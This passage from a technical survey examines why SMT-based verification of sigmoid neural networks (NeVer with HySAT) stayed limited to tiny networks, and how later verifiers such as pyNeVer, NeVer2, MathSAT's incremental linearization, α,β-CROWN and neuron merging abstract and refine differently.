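The number of neurons a solver can handle also depends on the settings. A network with 20 hidden neurons needs 200 boxes at p = 0.5 but 3,560 at p = 0.05. The size of the input box, the safety bounds and the time limit matter too, so the 20-neuron limit is specific to one set of experiments.

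Giacobbe and colleagues went further with their own monolithic formula. They verified quantized networks, which calculate with whole numbers of a few bits so that they can run on small devices. Their network recognised handwritten digits and had 890 neurons, although this count appears to include the 784 input pixels and ten outputs, which leaves at most 96 hidden neurons. These used a capped ReLU instead of a sigmoid. For versions with six to ten bits, the solver Boolector found every attack within 16 hours, with a median time of 3 hours 41 minutes.

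That result depended on how they wrote the sums. A formula can add a neuron's many weighted inputs one after another in a long chain, or in pairs, then pairs of pairs. With the chain, every run above six bits exceeded the time limit. Grundt and colleagues found a similar problem in iSAT, which turned long sums into lopsided structures, making its preparation time grow exponentially with the number of terms. Rebalancing the sums sped up both the preparation and the search for a solution.

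### Forces and torques in a robot arm

As Kuper noted, the follow-up paper replaced the arm's position with the forces and torques (turning forces) inside the arm. These include the effects of gravity, the arm's inertia and the Coriolis forces that arise when several parts rotate at once.

Such a prediction can help a robot detect contact. A force sensor inside the arm measures the arm's own forces plus any push from outside, so subtracting the predicted internal forces leaves the push. This was probably the intended use, because the 2011 paper cites a study of learning from such sensors, and its funding came from CHRIS, a European project on robots that cooperate with people. A bad prediction could make the control software register a contact that never happened or miss a real one.

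### Clamping and local safety

Kuper's objection that an engineer can clamp the output also applies to the new task. Clamping would rule out physically impossible forces, but a wrong prediction inside the permitted range would still hide a contact.

Clamping works because the permitted interval is the same for every input. Pulina and Tacchella's follow-up paper also considers local safety, in which the interval depends on the input. Kuper, who had only glanced at the follow-up, informally describes local safety as meaning that an input close to a training example should produce an output close to that example's output. In *Thoughts on “Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks”* (2016), she wrote that the follow-up had addressed some but not all of her concerns.

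One way to make the idea exact is the property that Guidotti and colleagues tested in 2023. For a chosen input x̂ with output ŷ, it requires that

‖x − x̂‖∞ ≤ ε implies ‖ν(x) − ŷ‖∞ < δ, for every x

The notation ‖ ‖∞ means the largest difference in any single component. If no input changes by more than ε, every output must stay within δ of its reference value. Leofante and colleagues classify such properties as local invariance.

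If ŷ is the network's own output at x̂, the property only requires the network to be stable near x̂. At the robot input where the network predicted 0.484 metres and the simulator gave 0.17, the network would pass if its predictions barely changed nearby. If ŷ is the correct value, as in Kuper's description, the network fails at this input unless δ exceeds the error of 0.314 metres.

A fixed clamp cannot enforce local safety. An engineer would have to store the examples and apply a different clamp around each one. Even that is impossible if the neighbourhoods of two examples overlap and their outputs differ by more than 2δ, because no network can then satisfy both conditions.

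Local safety should also be easier to check. Suppose the absolute values of a hidden neuron's input weights add up to 3 and ε is 0.05. The neuron's weighted sum can then move by at most 0.15 in either direction. This interval is at most 0.3 wide, which is less than one step at p = 0.5, so at most two of the ten boxes remain possible. For three such neurons, the solver has to consider at most eight combinations of boxes instead of 1,000.

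Proofs about neighbourhoods of individual examples cover little of the input space. If ε is 5 per cent of each input's range, each neighbourhood fills at most a millionth of a six-dimensional input box. Proofs for all 141 examples in the robot data would cover at most 0.014 per cent of the box, and the network could still misbehave everywhere else.

Kuper asked whether closeness would remain useful for inputs with many components, such as images, and what safety would mean for a classifier. Grundt and colleagues later tested a local property of this kind on handwritten digits. The output for the correct digit had to remain the largest when every pixel changed by at most 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. They checked each of the nine wrong digits separately for 20 images on two sigmoid networks, with 588 and 1,176 hidden neurons. Using its built-in sigmoid operation, iSAT proved 119 of the 360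 cases within four hours each and ran out of time on the others. It succeeded about equally often on both networks, so the number of neurons alone did not determine how hard a case was.

### The 2023 comparison

More than ten years after the 2012 paper, Guidotti and colleagues ran general-purpose SMT solvers on neural networks again. They used default settings and a plain encoding to measure what off-the-shelf tools could do.

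The data were 185 hours of sensor recordings from an electric motor on a test bench. The networks predicted two temperatures and the torque from the other measurements. The researchers used five network shapes, with 16 to 64 hidden neurons in one or two layers, and trained each shape with ReLU, logistic and tanh activations. They tested each network with three values of ε (0.001, 0.01 and 0.1) and two of δ (0.1 and 1), for a total of 90 queries with a time limit of one hour each.

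Of the four solvers selected, MathSAT and cvc5, the successor of CVC3, accept the exponential function, so they could attempt all 90 queries. Z3 and Yices2 could attempt only the 30 with ReLU networks. On those 30, MathSAT and cvc5 each solved 29, and Z3 and Yices2 each solved 26.

The results for logistic and tanh networks were much worse. MathSAT solved seven of the 30 logistic queries and none of the 30 tanh queries, and cvc5 solved none of either. All seven successes were proofs for δ = 1. The table gives MathSAT's times in seconds for that tolerance, with a dash where it reached the time limit:

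| Hidden neurons | ReLU, ε = 0.001 | ReLU, ε = 0.01 | ReLU, ε = 0.1 | Logistic, ε = 0.001 | Logistic, ε = 0.01 | Logistic, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 4.6 | 2.4 | 1.9 | 6.1 |
| 32 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 183 | 1,475 | – | – |
| 16 + 8 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 5.1 | 209 | 54 | 796 |
| 32 + 16 | 0.2 | 20 | – | – | – | – |
| 64 | 0.07 | 8.4 | 2,891 | – | – | – |

Solving time usually rose steeply as the neighbourhood grew. Guidotti and colleagues could not tell whether the number of neurons or the number of layers mattered more. No solver finished the hardest ReLU query for the network with layers of 32 and 16 neurons, while two finished it for the single layer of 64. But MathSAT took far longer on one layer of 32 than on two layers of 16 and 8.

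### How much the 2023 results show

The successes with logistic networks are weaker than they look. The researchers scaled the data to between 0 and 1, or between −1 and 1 for some activation functions, so a tolerance of 1 is at least half the range. A network could pass even if its predictions were useless for monitoring a motor.

Simple interval arithmetic would probably have settled some of these queries. The earlier bound on how far a small box of inputs can move the output, (w/4) · Σ_j |c_j| Σ_i |a_ji|, applies to a logistic network with one hidden layer if ε replaces w. MathSAT took almost 25 minutes on the query with 32 hidden neurons, nine inputs and ε = 0.001. For the output to move by 1 in that query, the double sum would have to exceed 4,000, an average of about 14 for each of its 288 terms. Weights large enough for that are unlikely in a network trained on scaled data.

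The 15 ReLU queries with δ = 0.1 were probably a weak test of the solvers. All four solvers found a violation in every one, even where no input could change by more than 0.001. If ŷ was the network's own output at x̂, some output must have moved at least 100 times as far as any input in each of five networks whose root mean squared error was only about 0.015. More likely, the reference output already differed by at least 0.1 from the network's prediction at x̂, so the solvers could have returned almost any input in the neighbourhood. Only the 15 queries with δ = 1 required a proof. MathSAT and cvc5 each solved 14 of them, and Z3 and Yices2 each solved 11.

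The paper's printed formula for a violation also mistakenly joins the input and output conditions with "implies" instead of "and", so any input outside the neighbourhood would satisfy it. The sample code requires both conditions, so the solvers probably received the correct formula.

MathSAT replaces the exponential with straight-line bounds and adds lines wherever a solution turns out to be false. Like NeVer's loop, this refinement is guided by counterexamples. If the straight-line version has no solution, the proof is complete. Confirming a violation is harder because the exact value of the exponential is almost always irrational, which may explain why MathSAT confirmed none in a logistic network.

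These experiments do not measure progress since 2012, because the solvers were given different problems. Guidotti and colleagues gave them the exponential itself and asked only about small neighbourhoods, while Pulina and Tacchella had used boxes. Still, MathSAT could prove results about logistic neurons only for networks with 16 to 32 of them, close to the old figure of 20.

Leofante and colleagues complained in 2018 that most researchers tested their tools on their own case studies, and asked for shared benchmarks and standards. Dedicated verifiers now have both. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) lists more than a dozen of these tools, a common language for writing properties called VNN-LIB, and an annual competition called VNN-COMP. Some dedicated verifiers still use a specialised form of SMT solving. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026), a framework for the convolutional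 networks common in image recognition, builds on Reluplex, whose arithmetic solver has its own rules for ReLU neurons.

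## Why did the approach stay limited to tiny networks?

In *Thoughts on “Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks”*, Kuper wrote that the robot network was tiny and that it was unclear whether NeVer's technique would scale to networks of realistic size. Pulina and Tacchella had already published a measurement that bears on this question. They wanted to know whether NeVer could start with a small p and skip the refinement, so they checked the three-neuron robot network against bounds of ±0.65 metres at three values of p. The box counts and joint choices below follow from the definition of the abstraction, and the other columns are their measurements:

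| p | Boxes per neuron | Joint choices for three neurons | Variables | Clauses | HySAT time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | 1,000 | 599 | 2,501 | 0.13 |
| 0.05 | 178 | 5.6 million | 5,273 | 29,322 | 30.26 |
| 0.005 | 2,676 | 1.9 · 10¹⁰ | 50,774 | 443,400 | 96,116 |

Each tenfold cut in p multiplied the formula's variables by 9 to 10 and its clauses by 12 to 15. HySAT's running time rose 233-fold with one cut and 3,176-fold with the next, reaching almost 27 hours. Even if the time rose by only the same 3,176-fold again, HySAT would need almost ten years after another tenfold cut.

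The extra precision contributed nothing to the proof, because HySAT had already proved the same bounds at p = 0.5.

Pulina and Tacchella estimate the size of the encoding by multiplying the number of variables by the number of clauses, and conclude that a tenfold gain in precision makes it at least 100 times larger. This exaggerates the growth, since a clause normally contains only a few of the variables. The running time grew much faster than this product. They tried only one network and one pair of bounds, so the growth factors may differ for others.

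### Counting the joint choices

If the solver knows which box each neuron uses, only a small set of linear constraints remains: is there an input that puts every weighted sum in its chosen step and pushes the output over a bound? The difficulty is the number of ways to choose one box per neuron. For small p, each neuron has about

B ≈ (2/p) · ln(4/p − 1) + 2

boxes. The logarithm is there because the saturated ends move outwards as p shrinks, so the steps have to cover a longer stretch of the axis. A network with m hidden neurons then has B^m joint choices. Twenty neurons give 10²⁰ at p = 0.5, before any refinement.

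Between the first two settings, the number of joint choices increased 5,640-fold but the time only 233-fold. Between the last two, the joint choices increased 3,398-fold and the time 3,176-fold. This similar growth suggests that HySAT found few shortcuts at the last two settings, but two settings are too few to establish a general rule, and each step of the search also takes longer in a larger formula.

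One likely reason is that finer boxes give HySAT less information about a wide interval than coarse ones do, assuming one implication per box as before. Suppose HySAT has narrowed a neuron's weighted sum y to at least 0.5 and below 1.0. At p = 0.5, one implication applies and confines the neuron's output s to [0.622, 0.747]. At p = 0.005, the same interval covers 100 boxes, so none of the implications applies yet and HySAT cannot use them to narrow s.

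Two one-sided rules for the start a of every step would have avoided this:

(y ≥ a) → (s ≥ σ(a))
(y < a + p) → (s ≤ σ(a) + p/4)

Together with similar rules for the saturated ends, these rules allow exactly the same pairs of y and s as the boxes, because the boxes' limits only rise from left to right, but each rule needs only one bound on y. At p = 0.005, HySAT could have deduced at once that s lies in [0.622, 0.732], which is tighter than the coarse box. That might have sped up the 27-hour run considerably, though nobody seems to have tried it on the robot network.

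### What clause learning can and cannot save

HySAT can rule out many joint choices at once. If it finds that a box of one neuron contradicts a box of another, a single clause excludes every joint choice containing that pair. In a network with 20 neurons at p = 0.5, this clause removes 10¹⁸ joint choices.

Many such contradictions exist when a network has more neurons than inputs. Each boundary between two boxes, such as y_j = 0.5, cuts the space of inputs along a flat surface. At p = 0.5 every neuron contributes nine parallel surfaces. If the network has six inputs, like the robot network, 20 neurons divide the input space into at most

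Σ_{i=0}^{6} C(20, i) · 9^i ≈ 2.2 · 10¹⁰

regions, where C(20, i) is the number of ways to choose i of the 20 neurons. Each region corresponds to one joint choice, so only about one joint choice in 4.6 billion can occur for any input. By coincidence, this number is close to the 1.9 · 10¹⁰ joint choices of the three-neuron network at p = 0.005, the 27-hour run.

For three neurons, the same formula gives all 1,000 joint choices. With fewer neurons than inputs, the weighted sums can normally vary independently, and only the limits of the input box restrict them. The robot network therefore had few impossible joint choices for clause learning to rule out.

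Learning also saves less when a contradiction involves many neurons. Take a network of 20 neurons, each with output weight 0.1, and a bias of −1. Its output exceeds 0.5 only if the neurons' values add up to more than 15. Suppose the solver has restricted the weighted sums of some neurons to below 0, which limits each of their values to 0.503 at p = 0.5, and has not restricted the others. It can exclude an output above 0.5 only once it has restricted 11 neurons, so the learned clause has to include all 11. There are 167,960 ways to choose 11 neurons out of 20, and the solver may have to learn a separate clause for many of them.

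The number of clauses can grow exponentially. In 1985 Armin Haken proved that resolution, the form of reasoning that underlies clause learning, needs exponentially many steps to show that n + 1 pigeons do not fit into n holes, one to a hole. Katz and colleagues proved in *Reluplex* that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every case in time polynomial in the network's size.

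### Wider networks need finer boxes

Adding neurons also makes the abstraction less accurate, because every new neuron adds its output weight to the sum that determines the slack.

The earlier example with three neurons needed a p of 0.111 for a safety margin of 0.05, which means 66 boxes per neuron. In a network with 30 neurons and weights of the same size, the sum rises from 1.8 to 18, so p has to be 0.0111 and each neuron needs 1,062 boxes. Ten times as many neurons therefore require about 160 times as many boxes in total.

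This calculation is pessimistic if the weights shrink as the network grows, which they often do because a wider network spreads the same output range over more neurons. If each weight shrinks in proportion to 1/m, the sum stays constant and p need not change. If each weight shrinks in proportion to 1/√m, as it does under many initialization schemes, the sum grows with √m, and a network 100 times as wide needs a p one-tenth as large. Pulina and Tacchella tested only three neurons in 2010, so we can't tell from their results which case applies to networks trained for their task.

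### One p for every neuron

NeVer applies the same p to every neuron and to the whole sigmoid, so much of the added detail is useless. For example, at p = 0.005 the steps extend to about ±6.68. At r = 6 the sigmoid rises by only about 0.000012 over a step, but the box is 0.00125 high, about 100 times that. A step several times as wide would have been just as accurate there.

Cutting the vertical axis into equal parts would have avoided this waste. If each box covers a rise of exactly p/4, with the real values of σ as its limits, the slack stays the same and every neuron needs 4/p boxes (when that is a whole number). This saves only two of the ten boxes at p = 0.5, but at p = 0.005 it needs 800 boxes instead of 2,676, which reduces the number of joint choices for three neurons by a factor of 37.

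Using a single p also means refining unimportant neurons as much as important ones. A neuron with an output weight of 0.01 contributes only 0.00125 to the slack at p = 0.5, or about a millimetre in the robot example, so finer boxes for it hardly improve the result. But in the run that proved ±0.575 metres, such a neuron would have gone from 10 boxes to 34 like the others. In the worst case, this alone would have made the last search 3.4 times as long.

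NeVer also refined the abstraction uniformly over the input box. Each new formula covered the whole box, so the search had to exclude the same safe regions again. If HySAT rules out counterexamples in a region at a coarse p, the concrete network is safe there because the abstraction is consistent, so NeVer could have left that region out of all later passes.

### Weighted sums that share their inputs

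HySAT narrows intervals one constraint at a time, which works poorly for several sums of the same inputs. Suppose two hidden neurons receive

y₁ = x₁ + x₂ + x₃
y₂ = x₁ + x₂ + 0.9x₃

with every input between −1 and 1, and the solver has to check a pair of boxes that require y₁ ≥ 0 and y₂ ≤ −0.2. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives y₁ − y₂ = 0.1x₃, which is never more than 0.1. The boxes require a difference of at least 0.2, so they contradict each other.

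Interval propagation does not subtract equations. From y₁ ≥ 0 it can deduce only that x₁ is at least −2, and from y₂ ≤ −0.2 only that x₁ is at most 1.7. Neither bound narrows x₁'s interval of [−1, 1]. The intervals of the other two inputs do not narrow either, so HySAT has to split. If it takes the half with x₁ ≥ 0, propagation lowers the upper limit of x₂ to 0.7 and that of x₃ to 0.889, then stops again. Further splits eventually exclude every part, but a solver with exact linear arithmetic finds the contradiction without splitting.

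This weakness was in the solver, and its developers addressed it soon afterwards in a successor project. In *Integration of an LP Solver into Interval Constraint Propagation*, Becker, Dumitriu and colleagues (2011) added a linear-programming solver to iSAT because interval arithmetic is known to be less efficient on linear problems, and they reported that this can improve iSAT's overall performance. The boxed network would have been a natural use for it, as all its arithmetic is linear.

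### A second hidden layer

The 2010 method covers one hidden layer. It would be simple to extend to a second, since the same boxes can replace the sigmoids there and the abstraction stays consistent. But the second layer receives intervals even when the input is a single point, which makes its results less accurate.

Take the earlier example of three neurons with weighted sums of 0.7, −0.3 and 1.2, and let them feed one neuron in a second hidden layer with a bias of −1.5. At p = 0.5 the calculation is:

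| First-layer neuron | Box for σ | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | [0.6225, 0.7475] | 2 | [1.2450, 1.4950] |
| 2 | [0.3775, 0.5025] | −1.5 | [−0.7538, −0.5663] |
| 3 | [0.7311, 0.8561] | 1.5 | [1.0967, 1.2842] |
| Sum with bias | | | [0.0879, 0.7129] |

The real weighted sum is 0.351, and the second-layer neuron outputs 0.587. Its abstract input spans two steps of the sigmoid, so its abstract output runs from the lower limit of one box to the upper limit of the next, [0.500, 0.7475], which is about twice the height of a single box.

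Halving p to 0.25 brings the height back to 0.125 for this input but raises the number of boxes per neuron from ten to 24. Two layers of three neurons then have 24⁶, or about 190 million, joint choices of boxes, compared with 1,000 for one layer of three neurons at p = 0.5.

In general, if e is the largest height of the intervals that a layer passes on, and W is the sum of the absolute weights with which a neuron in the next layer receives them, that neuron's output interval has a height of at most

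(W/4) · e + p/2

The factor 1/4 is again the largest slope of the sigmoid. If W is above 4, each layer can enlarge the error from the layer before. A neuron that receives 100 values with an average absolute weight of 0.2 has W = 20, which allows the error to grow fivefold per layer. The actual growth is smaller when neurons are saturated, since the slope is much lower there. No interval can be higher than 1, but an interval close to that height gives the solver no useful information.

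### What better machines and solvers could have changed

Pulina and Tacchella ran their experiments on desktop computers with 2.13 GHz Intel Core 2 Duo processors and 4 GB of memory. A machine ten times as fast would have cut the 27-hour run to under three hours, but the running time would have grown just as steeply as p fell. If the time kept growing as it did between the last two settings, the faster machine could only halve p in the same time. If the time grows with the number of joint choices, the faster machine could handle only one more neuron at p = 0.5. For a network with six inputs and more than six neurons, the limit on the number of regions grows more slowly as neurons are added, and the same speed-up could take a network from 20 neurons to 28.

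The size of the formula was probably not the main obstacle. In his thesis on the iSAT algorithm, *Efficient Solving of Large Arithmetic Constraint Systems with Complex Boolean Structure*, Herde (2011) reports that iSAT can handle formulas with tens of thousands of Boolean and real variables. The check at p = 0.05 had only 5,273 variables but took 233 times as long as the check at p = 0.5.

NeVer could have removed the problem with shared inputs by switching to a solver with exact linear arithmetic, without changing its abstraction. But the leading solvers struggled with formulas like NeVer's in Pulina and Tacchella's 2011 comparison, which suggests the gain would have been limited. Exact arithmetic finds contradictions between boxes faster, but the solver still has to choose the boxes.

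Keeping the sigmoids without the boxes did not solve the problem either. Leofante and colleagues write that the 2015 work by Scheibler and colleagues had essentially the same limitations as the 2012 work. Such networks remained difficult for general-purpose solvers even on faster machines. In 2023, MathSAT solved only a few of the logistic queries that Guidotti and colleagues gave it on a workstation with a 3.6 GHz Xeon processor, 16 cores and 256 GB of memory.

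The remaining causes come from the abstraction and its refinement. The output weights determine how small p has to be, using a single p creates unneeded boxes, and each additional layer widens the intervals. All three increase the number of boxes before the search begins, so a faster solver would have reached the same limits at a somewhat larger network.

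## How do later verifiers abstract and refine differently?

NeVer enclosed every neuron's activation function in the same flat boxes and made all of them finer after each spurious counterexample. Some later tools refine neurons individually, a change that came from NeVer's own developers. Others enclose the activation function between sloped lines, or merge neurons so that the solver has a smaller network to search. These two approaches share only the general pattern of CEGAR with NeVer.

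### Refining one neuron at a time

In *NeVer 2.0* (2020), Dario Guidotti, another Genoa researcher, joined Pulina and Tacchella to present a prototype that again combined training, verification and repair, but for networks with several hidden layers. Its own abstraction-refinement algorithms were not ready, so it passed networks to three outside verifiers: Marabou, which uses SMT solving; ERAN, which uses abstract interpretation; and MIPVerify, which uses mixed integer programming (optimisation in which some variables must be whole numbers).

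The main experiment tested pruning, which removes weights or whole neurons that contribute little to the output. The researchers trained ReLU networks with 112 and 224 hidden neurons on images of handwritten digits and of clothing. Without pruning, the verifiers solved almost none of the queries. After neurons were pruned from the smaller digit network at the mildest of three settings, Marabou solved 18 queries, MIPVerify 16 and ERAN 20. Part of the gain came from the special training that prepares a network for pruning, since ERAN already solved 20 queries before any neurons were removed. The verifiers usually solved far fewer queries after heavier pruning. A proof about a pruned network does not apply to the original, so an engineer has to use the pruned one.

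The researchers' own algorithm followed in 2021. Guidotti, Pulina and Tacchella, in *pyNeVer*, represent the possible values of a layer as stars, a technique they took from NNV, a verifier developed at Vanderbilt University. A star consists of a centre c, some directions v₁, …, v_k and linear constraints on how far a point may lie along each direction:

{c + x₁v₁ + … + x_k v_k, where Cx ≤ d}

Suppose two neurons both receive the same x from [−2, 2]. Their star has the centre (0, 0), the single direction (1, 1) and the constraint −2 ≤ x₁ ≤ 2. The star is a line segment, whereas separate intervals for the two neurons would give a square. To pass a star through a layer's weighted sums, pyNeVer multiplies the centre and the directions by the weights and adds the biases to the centre. The result is exact, so it preserves the dependence between neurons that share inputs.

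Only the activation functions need an abstraction. For each ReLU neuron, pyNeVer uses linear programming to find the lowest and highest possible weighted sum, L and U. If L is at least 0, the neuron leaves its input unchanged, and if U is at most 0, it outputs zero. Otherwise the neuron's refinement level decides what happens:

- At level 0, a triangle with corners (L, 0), (0, 0) and (U, U) replaces the function. For sums between −1 and 2, the triangle allows outputs up to 0.667 at an input of 0, where the real output is 0.
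- At any higher level, pyNeVer cuts the star in two at zero. The function is a straight line in each half, so nothing is lost.

Cutting at every uncertain neuron gives exact results, but the number of stars can double each time, so 30 such neurons could produce more than a billion. A mixed analysis cuts at only one neuron per layer and uses triangles for the rest. Guidotti and colleagues compared these two settings with triangles alone on ACAS Xu, the aircraft collision-avoidance system. From 84 queries they kept the nine that triangles alone could not settle, and the property holds in all nine.

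| Setting | Proved | Total time (s) |
|---|---|---|
| Triangles only | 0 of 9 | 24 |
| Mixed | 7 of 9 | 148 |
| Cutting everywhere | 9 of 9 | 1,422 |

The mixed analysis proved most of the properties in about a tenth of the time. But one version of ERAN proved eight of the nine properties without attempting a complete analysis, so a better abstraction worked about as well as selective cutting.

Demarchi, Guidotti and colleagues (2024), in *NeVer2*, added a graphical interface and a much larger comparison. They used NNV and α,β-CROWN, a verifier that had won the previous three VNN-COMP competitions, on 499 queries with a limit of 15 minutes each:

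| Task | Neurons per network | Queries | Triangles only | Mixed | Cutting everywhere | NNV | α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 300 | 172 | 61 | 78 | 100 | 61 | 170 |
| Cruise control | 30–90 | 15 | 0 | 0 | 15 | – | – |
| Cartpole | 128 | 100 | 95 | 95 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Lunar lander | 192 | 100 | 18 | 18 | 99 | 96 | 100 |
| Dubins rejoin | 768 | 96 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 2 | 96 |
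| Drone hovering | 48–448 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 12 | 12 | 16 |
| Total | | 499 | 179 | 196 | 332 | 271 | 482 |

Neither rival tool could express the input conditions of the cruise-control task. Of the 484 queries that all three tools supported, NeVer2 solved 317 by cutting everywhere, and α,β-CROWN solved all but two. The gap was widest on the largest network, where the number of stars grew too fast for NeVer2.

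The mixed analysis proved only 17 more properties than the triangles alone, all of them on ACAS Xu. Neither setting proved any properties for cruise control or drone hovering, because every property in those tasks is false and an over-approximation can only prove true ones.

The mixed analysis cuts at the neuron with the widest bounds in each layer. Demarchi and colleagues' algorithm applies this cut to every star in the list, so the number of stars can double at each layer and reach 64 after six layers, although they describe the growth as quadratic in the number of layers.

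In these experiments, no counterexample triggered or guided the refinement. The successors kept NeVer's definition of a consistent abstraction but dropped the boxes, the solver and the loop. Guidotti and colleagues implemented a sigmoid abstraction in pyNeVer but reported results only for ReLU networks, and Demarchi and colleagues restrict NeVer2 to ReLU benchmarks. A likely reason for the shift to ReLU is that a single cut makes a ReLU neuron exact, while a sigmoid is curved, so no finite number of cuts can make it exact.

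### Sloped lines instead of flat boxes

Sloped lines follow the sigmoid much more closely than NeVer's boxes. To the right of zero the sigmoid bends downwards, so a secant, the straight line joining two points on the curve, is a lower bound between those points. A tangent, which touches the curve at one point, is an upper bound. To the left of zero, the secant is the upper bound and the tangent is the lower one.

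On the step from 0.5 to 1.0, the secant through the end points and the tangent at the midpoint give

0.6225 + 0.2172 · (r − 0.5) ≤ σ(r) ≤ 0.6792 + 0.2179 · (r − 0.75)

The two lines are 0.0022 apart at the left end and 0.0026 at the right end. NeVer's box on this step is p/4 = 0.125 high, almost 50 times the larger gap.

On any step of width p that starts at a multiple of p, the gap is at most about p²/83, because the sigmoid's second derivative never exceeds 0.0962 in absolute value. At the ends of the step, the tangent is therefore at most 0.0962 · (p/2)²/2 from the curve, and the secant touches the curve there.

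In the earlier example network with output weights 0.8, −0.6 and 0.4, the boxes at p = 0.5 gave an output of up to 0.714, which produced a spurious counterexample to the safety bound of 0.7. Tangents and secants on the same steps give an output between 0.583 and 0.587, so this counterexample does not arise.

The sloped lines also reduce the number of cases. Proving safety with a margin of 0.05 took 66 boxes per neuron in that network, which gives about 287,000 joint choices for three neurons. With sloped lines, p = 1.5 is enough, so each neuron needs only six sloped pieces and one flat box at each end, and three neurons have 512 joint choices.

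MathSAT, the only solver that proved anything about logistic networks in the 2023 comparison, does not lay out its lines in advance. Cimatti, Griggio and colleagues (2017), in *Satisfiability Modulo Transcendental Functions via Incremental Linearization*, explain how it adds them as needed:

1. Replace exp(x) with a new variable y and a few general facts, such as y > 0.
2. Solve the resulting linear problem exactly. If it has no solution, the proof is complete.
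3. Otherwise, compare the proposed y with the real value of exp(x) at the proposed x.
4. If y is too low, add the tangent at that point. If it is too high, add secants from that point to its neighbours. Return to step 2.

Suppose the solver proposes x = 1 and y = 2. The real value is 2.718, so MathSAT adds the tangent y ≥ 2.718x, which is true for every x and rules out many other wrong points too. If the solver then proposes x = 0.5 and y = 1.9, the value is too high, because exp(0.5) is 1.649. Secants to the points at 0 and 1 exclude it:

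y ≤ 1 + 1.297x, for x from 0 to 0.5
y ≤ 1.649 + 2.139 · (x − 0.5), for x from 0.5 to 1

Since most of these values are irrational, the solver works with fractions that it rounds to the safe side.

Here the counterexample determines where the abstraction becomes finer, as in CEGAR. Each new line refines the abstraction of one function near one point. The lines remain valid for the rest of the search, so the abstraction, unlike NeVer's, can only become tighter.

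Like other guided refinements, this one may need many rounds. A logistic neuron is also more complicated for MathSAT than a single curve, because the equation 1 = z · (1 + exp(−r)) multiplies two unknowns and the solver has to approximate that product as well as the exponential. This may be why MathSAT solved so few of the logistic queries in 2023.

### Bounding a network without a solver

The leading verifiers use sloped lines differently, with a method called linear bound propagation. They give each neuron one upper and one lower line over its whole range of inputs. For inputs from −2 to 2, for example,

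0.4726 + 0.2040r ≤ σ(r) ≤ 0.5274 + 0.2040r

These two lines are 0.055 apart everywhere. They are more than twice as tight as NeVer's ten boxes at p = 0.5, and the solver does not have to choose among boxes.

The made-up network that outputs σ(x) − σ(x) shows how a proof works. To find an upper bound on the output, the verifier uses the upper line for the first neuron and the lower line for the second. The terms with x cancel, which leaves 0.055. The same argument gives a lower bound of −0.055, so the safety bounds of ±0.45 hold. HySAT had to split the interval for x and learn clauses to prove the same safety bounds.

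In a larger network, the verifier starts at the output and replaces neurons with lines, layer by layer, until it has a linear function of the inputs. This function reaches its highest value over an input box at a corner, and the signs of the coefficients determine which one. These steps use only multiplication and addition, which graphics processors do quickly.

When the resulting bounds are too wide, the verifier uses branch and bound, which splits the range of one neuron and calculates new lines for each part. Splitting a ReLU neuron at zero makes the lines exact, but a curved function has no such point. Shi, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities*, calculate good splitting points in advance and store them in a table. They choose the neuron by estimating how much each split would improve the bounds. Their method is part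 of α,β-CROWN.

Each split applies only to its own branch, and the verifier never returns to a branch it has proved safe, whereas NeVer started again on the whole input box in every pass.

### Merging neurons

Merging neurons, like pruning, makes a network smaller, but a proof about the merged network also holds for the original. Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz developed the method for ReLU networks in *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification*. The property to be proved must have the form "the output never exceeds h".

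The method first rewrites the network, splitting neurons where necessary, so that raising a neuron's value either always raises the output or always lowers it. It can then merge two neurons that raise the output. For each incoming connection, the merged neuron takes the larger of the two weights, and its outgoing weight is the sum of theirs. If the incoming values are never negative, the merged neuron's value is at least as high as either original's, so the output cannot fall. For neurons that lower the output, the method takes the smaller incoming weights instead.

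Take three neurons that receive u and v, both between 0 and 1, with no biases and a limit of h = 5:

| Neuron | Weight of u | Weight of v | Outgoing weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.5 | −1 | 1 |
| 3 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| All three merged | 2 | 1 | 3 |

The merged network outputs 9 at u = v = 1, far above the limit, but the original outputs only 1.5 there, so the counterexample is spurious. The merged neuron has the value 3 at this input, while the original neurons have the values 1, 0.5 and 0. Neuron 3 differs most, so the refinement separates it from the merged neuron. The resulting two-neuron network never exceeds 4, which completes the proof. Separating neuron 1 or neuron 2 instead would have left outputs of up to 6 or 6.5, respectively, and the solver would have needed another round.

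Elboher and colleagues used Marabou to check the merged networks, and merging raised the number of ACAS Xu queries it solved from 35 to 58. In *Abstraction and Refinement* (2022), Liu, Xing and colleagues proposed another way to shrink a network, with a refinement that excludes each spurious counterexample. Their method cut verification time by up to 86.3 per cent with Marabou and up to 78 per cent with Planet, another verifier. They report that it was 11.6 to 26.6 times as fast as the closest earlier abstraction-refinement method.

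Both methods follow CEGAR, but neither uses NeVer's boxes or its uniform refinement. Instead, they reduce the number of neurons and leave each activation function exact. The argument for merging requires only that the activation function be non-decreasing and non-negative, so it would also work for the logistic function, although both groups tested ReLU networks.

### Sigmoid and tanh networks today

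*Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts* noted in 2022 that several solvers could handle sigmoids, but that they abstracted each one only once and had no way to keep refining the abstraction. It addressed this by adding a CEGAR loop around an existing verifier. Networks of the same type have since become part of VNN-COMP, the annual verification competition.

Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report how seven tools performed on 25 sets of queries. The organizers ran every tool on machines of equal cost. A correct answer earned 10 points and a wrong one lost 150. Four of the sets contain sigmoids, and the table shows how many queries the three highest-ranked tools solved in each:

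| Set | Task of the network | Parameters | Queries | α,β-CROWN | NeuralSAT | PyRAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dist-shift | recognising distorted digits | 342,000–855,000 | 72 | 72 | 72 | 71 |
| nn4sys | predictions for databases and video streaming | 33,000–37 million | 194 | 194 | 120 | 40 |
| ml4acopf | predicting settings for a power grid | 4,000–680,000 | 69 | 63 | – | 39 |
| yolo | detecting objects in images | – | 72 | 61 | 52 | 40 |

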